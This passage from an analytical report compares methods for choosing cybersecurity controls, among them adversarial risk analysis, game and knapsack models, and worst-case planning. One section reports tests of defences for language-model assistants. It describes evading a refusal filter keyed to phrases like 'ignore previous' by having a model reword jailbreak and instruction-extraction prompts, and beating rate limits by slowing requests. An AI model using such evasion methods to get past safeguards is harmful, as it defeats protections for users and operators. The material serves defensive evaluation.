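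For the two entry points, suppose the company believes that a share q of attacks will go to the weaker point and the rest will still split 80 to 20. Concentrating then gives a success rate of

0.18(1 − q) + 0.50q = 0.18 + 0.32q,

while spreading gives 0.30 whatever q is. Concentrating is therefore better only if q is below 37.5%. The company need not estimate q precisely, as long as it can tell which side of that figure it is on.

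Rios Insua and colleagues work through the case of a Spanish document-management company with 60 staff and 90 computers. It faces fires, computer viruses and a competitor that might flood its website with traffic to win its customers. Protection against flooding comes in four sizes, measured in gigabits of traffic per second. The researchers simulated the competitor's decision 1,000 times for each size, allowing up to 30 attacks. Their published probabilities give these averages:

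| Protection | Cost | Average number of attacks | Chance of no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 27.8 | 0% |
| 2 gigabits | €2,400 | 27.8 | 0% |
| 5 gigabits | €3,600 | 26.6 | 0% |
| 10 gigabits | €4,800 | 21.3 | 0% |
| 1,000 gigabits | €12,000 | 0 | 100% |

The smaller services hardly deter the competitor. The company estimates that only about 3% of attacks would be large enough to overwhelm the 10-gigabit service, yet the competitor still plans 21 attacks on average. Each attack costs it only €792 and has a 0.2% chance of being detected, and the model assumes an attacker who likes to gamble on a small chance of success.

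Assuming a fixed frequency of 28 attacks would overstate the flooding losses that remain with the 10-gigabit service by about 30%. It would make no difference with the largest service, which absorbs every attack. The case also covers only deterrence, because the simulated competitor can either flood the website or do nothing. It cannot switch to another target, and such a switch is what reversed the choice between the two entry points.

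The best portfolio combines the largest service with a firewall, a fire-detection system and comprehensive insurance. Its expected utility is 0.9954, compared with 0.9950 for the next best, which has cheaper insurance. Such a small gap means little when many inputs are judgements, and the researchers recommend checking whether changing the inputs changes the best portfolio.

### A game, a knapsack and a combination of the two

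*Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, by Fielder and colleagues, compares three ways to spend the same budget on defending against attackers who use ready-made tools. The case study has seven controls, 12 software vulnerabilities and three network layers, with more sensitive data in the deeper layers. Buying every control at its highest level would cost 82 units.

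- The full game treats every affordable combination of controls as a possible move for the defender and every target as a possible move for the attacker. Its solution is usually a mixed strategy.
- The pure knapsack is a multiple-choice knapsack over the controls and their levels.
- The hybrid first solves small games for each control, to find how best to implement it. A knapsack calculation then selects from those solutions.

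Both sides move at the same time, so the attacker does not see the defences. The researchers judged each method by the expected damage at the weakest target. The results depended mainly on indirect costs, such as slower systems and annoyed staff:

| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| No indirect costs | The full game is at least as good as the others and often better; the hybrid and the knapsack give identical results |
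| Ordinary indirect costs, small budget | The full game generally protects the weakest target best |
| Ordinary indirect costs, large budget | The hybrid does best; the others never fully cover the weakest target, even with the maximum budget |
| High indirect costs | The hybrid's lead over both other methods grows |

The full game's solution is also the hardest to implement. With a budget of 18, it is a mix of four packages, with probabilities of 41.3%, 35.5%, 23% and 0.1%. The researchers interpret these probabilities as shares of an organisation's devices, so a web application firewall, for example, would cover only the most important 23% of systems. The knapsack solution has one level for each control. The hybrid solution usually does too, but with a budget of 48 it splits one control between two levels.

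The hybrid leads at large budgets partly because the comparison measures only damage. The full game and the knapsack exclude some controls because their indirect costs outweigh their benefit, but the comparison leaves out the costs this avoids.

The study also does not show how much a company loses by ignoring attackers' responses, because even its pure knapsack maximises the result at the weakest target. An ordinary knapsack adds up losses using past attack frequencies. An organisation can therefore guard against attackers who change targets by having its knapsack calculation minimise the loss at the weakest target instead of the total loss. It does not need to solve a full game.

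### Applying a game to a standard catalogue

Léveillé and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues*, designed a method for the long menus that organisations actually use. They submitted it in March 2025 and published it in April 2026. Analysts have to supply:

- a list of threats to each asset, and the controls from the catalogue that could help against them;
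- a rating of every control's effect on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of every asset;
- the cost of each control, which controls are compulsory and which depend on others;
- a budget;
- an attacker profile, which lists in order the assets and properties that the attacker is likely to target.

The ratings run from "none" (0) to "very high" (0.9). The method combines them by multiplying miss rates.

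The researchers' example is an imaginary Canadian military system that collects battlefield data from sensors. It has seven assets and 47 relevant controls, so the analysts must fill in 987 ratings. All the controls would cost $1.96 million, but the budget is $950,000. Eight controls are compulsory and 39 are optional. For an attacker interested in the user interfaces, the processing system and the database, the software took 11 seconds to select 22 of the optional controls. With 50 optional controls, about a sixth of the Canadian government's catalogue, it takes about an hour.

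Léveillé and Jaskolka say their method is practical because it doesn't need the probability that an attack will succeed. But the ratings it uses have much the same role in the calculation and are no easier to verify.

A more serious weakness is that the attacker in this game never responds to the defence. The analyst guesses the targets, and the software finds the best defence for that guess. In the example, the selected portfolio contains no controls on physical access because the expected attacker is not interested in the sensors. An attacker who learned this could tamper with a sensor, just as attackers moved to the unprotected entry point. The researchers recommend rerunning the calculation with other profiles. A company could also test each resulting portfolio against every profile and apply the worst-case rule.

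### Rewording attacks on AI systems

Attackers can also keep the same target and change their method. One of the simplest changes is to reword a prompt. Researchers have defeated many published AI defences by designing attacks specifically for them.

OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, June 2026) tested controls against five of them, using four simple imitation assistants. The first had no defences. The second had a refusal filter with eight patterns for phrases such as "ignore previous". The third had usage limits, which capped the length of replies, permitted only one model, and allowed at most five requests per second from each address. The fourth had all these controls, plus a login for its list of tools and a filter that removed passwords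 and personal data.

A scanner sent 17 kinds of test attack and counted the weaknesses it found:

| Threat | No defences | Refusal filter | Usage limits | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools open to anyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Disclosure of the assistant's standing instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
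| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The usage limits appear to stop jailbreaks and data leaks only because the scanner sent its requests in quick succession from one address. The assistant rejected any requests above five a second, whatever they contained, so an attacker who sent them more slowly would have got through.

Maiorano then took a larger set of 60 attacks and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reword each one in five ways while avoiding words likely to trigger a filter. The refusal filter blocked 20% of the original jailbreaks but only 5% of the reworded ones. For attempts to extract the standing instructions, the share blocked fell from 25% to zero.

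The usage limits blocked none of the attacks before or after rewording, but this result needs caution because Maiorano had slowed the requests to below five a second. At full speed, the limits had blocked at least 98% of the attacks.

The refusal filter's measured decline is based on small numbers. The filter blocked four of 20 original jailbreaks and five of 100 reworded ones. For attempts to extract the instructions, it blocked two of eight originals and none of 40 reworded versions. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 rewordings by hand to see whether they still had the same aim. On the other hand, one model produced all the rewordings from a single instruction, and a determined attacker could probably do better.

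He also put a real Gemini model behind the filter, found the same blocking rates, and concluded that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable. But the test counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a particular phrase, so it could have missed refusals worded differently.

Even a modest drop in a control's effectiveness can change whether it is worth buying. Suppose jailbreaks would cost a company $100,000 a year and a filter costs $10,000. If the filter blocks 20% of them, it saves $20,000 and is worth buying. If attackers reword their prompts and the filter blocks only 5%, it saves $5,000, which is less than it costs.

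### Which controls keep their measured value

These results suggest that controls on access and resources may keep their measured value better than filters on wording. A filter has to recognise an attack however it is phrased, and an attacker can rewrite a failed prompt with almost no effort. Access control does not depend on how a request is phrased, so to get past it the attacker needs another account, a mistake in the permissions or a different route to the data.

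The reasoning is sound, but there is little direct evidence for it. Maiorano did not repeat the test of the tool login with reworded attacks. The usage limits could not get worse in the rewording test because they blocked nothing even before the attacks were reworded. But when the attacks slowed down, the limits' block rate fell from at least 98% to zero, the largest decline in the study.

That decline makes sense given what the control restricts. A limit of five requests a second still holds one address to 432,000 requests a day, so it keeps much of its value against excessive use, at least until the attacker finds more addresses. The limit doesn't directly restrict jailbreaks, and its score against them depended on the scanner's speed. A company should therefore credit a control only with the threats it restricts directly, even if a test shows other benefits.

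Access and resource controls can also fail when attackers look for gaps, as in the attack on Claude Code that used the exempt "ping" command. Attackers switching to other routes may partly explain why multi-factor authentication appears to protect individual accounts far better than whole companies.

Filters that do not rely on fixed phrases are also sensitive to the attacker's method. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of seven safeguards, the guard model let through 3% of attacks of one kind and 19% of another. Using only the 3% figure would understate the remaining loss from the second kind by a factor of six.

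How hard it is for an attacker to get round a control is probably a better guide than whether the control acts on wording or access. To measure this, a company could tell its testers how each control works, give them the same time to defeat each one, and use their success rate against each one in its calculations.

### Does planning for the strongest attacker waste money?

Critics of worst-case models can object that many attackers run the same automated tool against thousands of targets, and that most do not study a company's defences. If a company spreads its money over both entry points to stop an attacker who does study them, and no such attacker comes, attacks succeed at a rate of 0.30 instead of 0.18, which means two-thirds more breaches.

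The zero-sum assumption adds to the pessimism because it treats attackers as seeking the greatest possible damage, while real criminals want money. Fielder and colleagues show that the defender's best strategy still stays the same if the attacker's gain is a fixed share of the loss, as when a thief sells stolen data for a tenth of its value. The assumption can mislead when attackers and defenders value the targets differently, for instance if nobody would buy the data whose theft would hurt a company most.

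Shukla and colleagues measured the price of caution in their grid model. They planned for an attacker with unlimited resources and compared the results with those of a defender who knew the attacker's real budget. In the worst case the cautious plan's expected loss was 24.9% higher. The gap depended on both budgets:

| Defender could fully protect | Attacker's maximum total effort | Extra expected loss from the cautious plan |
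|---|---|---|
| Two generators | One-third of a full attack on one generator | 22.9% |
| One generator | One-third of a full attack on one generator | 1.8% |
| One generator | Full attacks on two generators | 0.2% |

Caution was therefore expensive mainly when a well-funded defender faced a weak attacker, whose attacks did little damage anyway. The clearest support for the objection comes from the case where the attacker could not afford even the smallest attack. The cautious defender needed no protection then, but still spent as much of its budget as it could.

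*Optimizing Investments in Cyber Hygiene for Protecting Healthcare Users* offers contrary evidence. It tested game-based plans for training hospital staff against simulated attackers, including two kinds that did not respond to the defences. One kind targeted staff groups in proportion to the value of the data each group could reach, and the other targeted them at random. On average, the game-based plans did 28% to 43% better than two simple rules for choosing the level of training, and at worst they did about 2% worse.

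The rules were weak baselines, however. One always chose the highest level, which for one type of training meant games. By the study's own figures, games worked less well than videos and took twice as much staff time. The study did not include a plan optimised for known attack frequencies, the alternative that critics of worst-case models would propose.

Adversarial risk analysis offers a compromise because it weights the strongest attacker according to how likely the company thinks that attacker is. For the two entry points, the cautious choice is worse by 0.12 if attackers don't respond (0.30 − 0.18), and concentrating is worse by 0.20 if they do (0.50 − 0.30). The two choices break even when 37.5% of attackers respond, which is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.20). A company might reasonably estimate a lower share when changing targets requires inside knowledge or physical access. A lower estimate would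 be harder to justify for a prompt filter, because any attacker can ask a language model for five new versions of a prompt.
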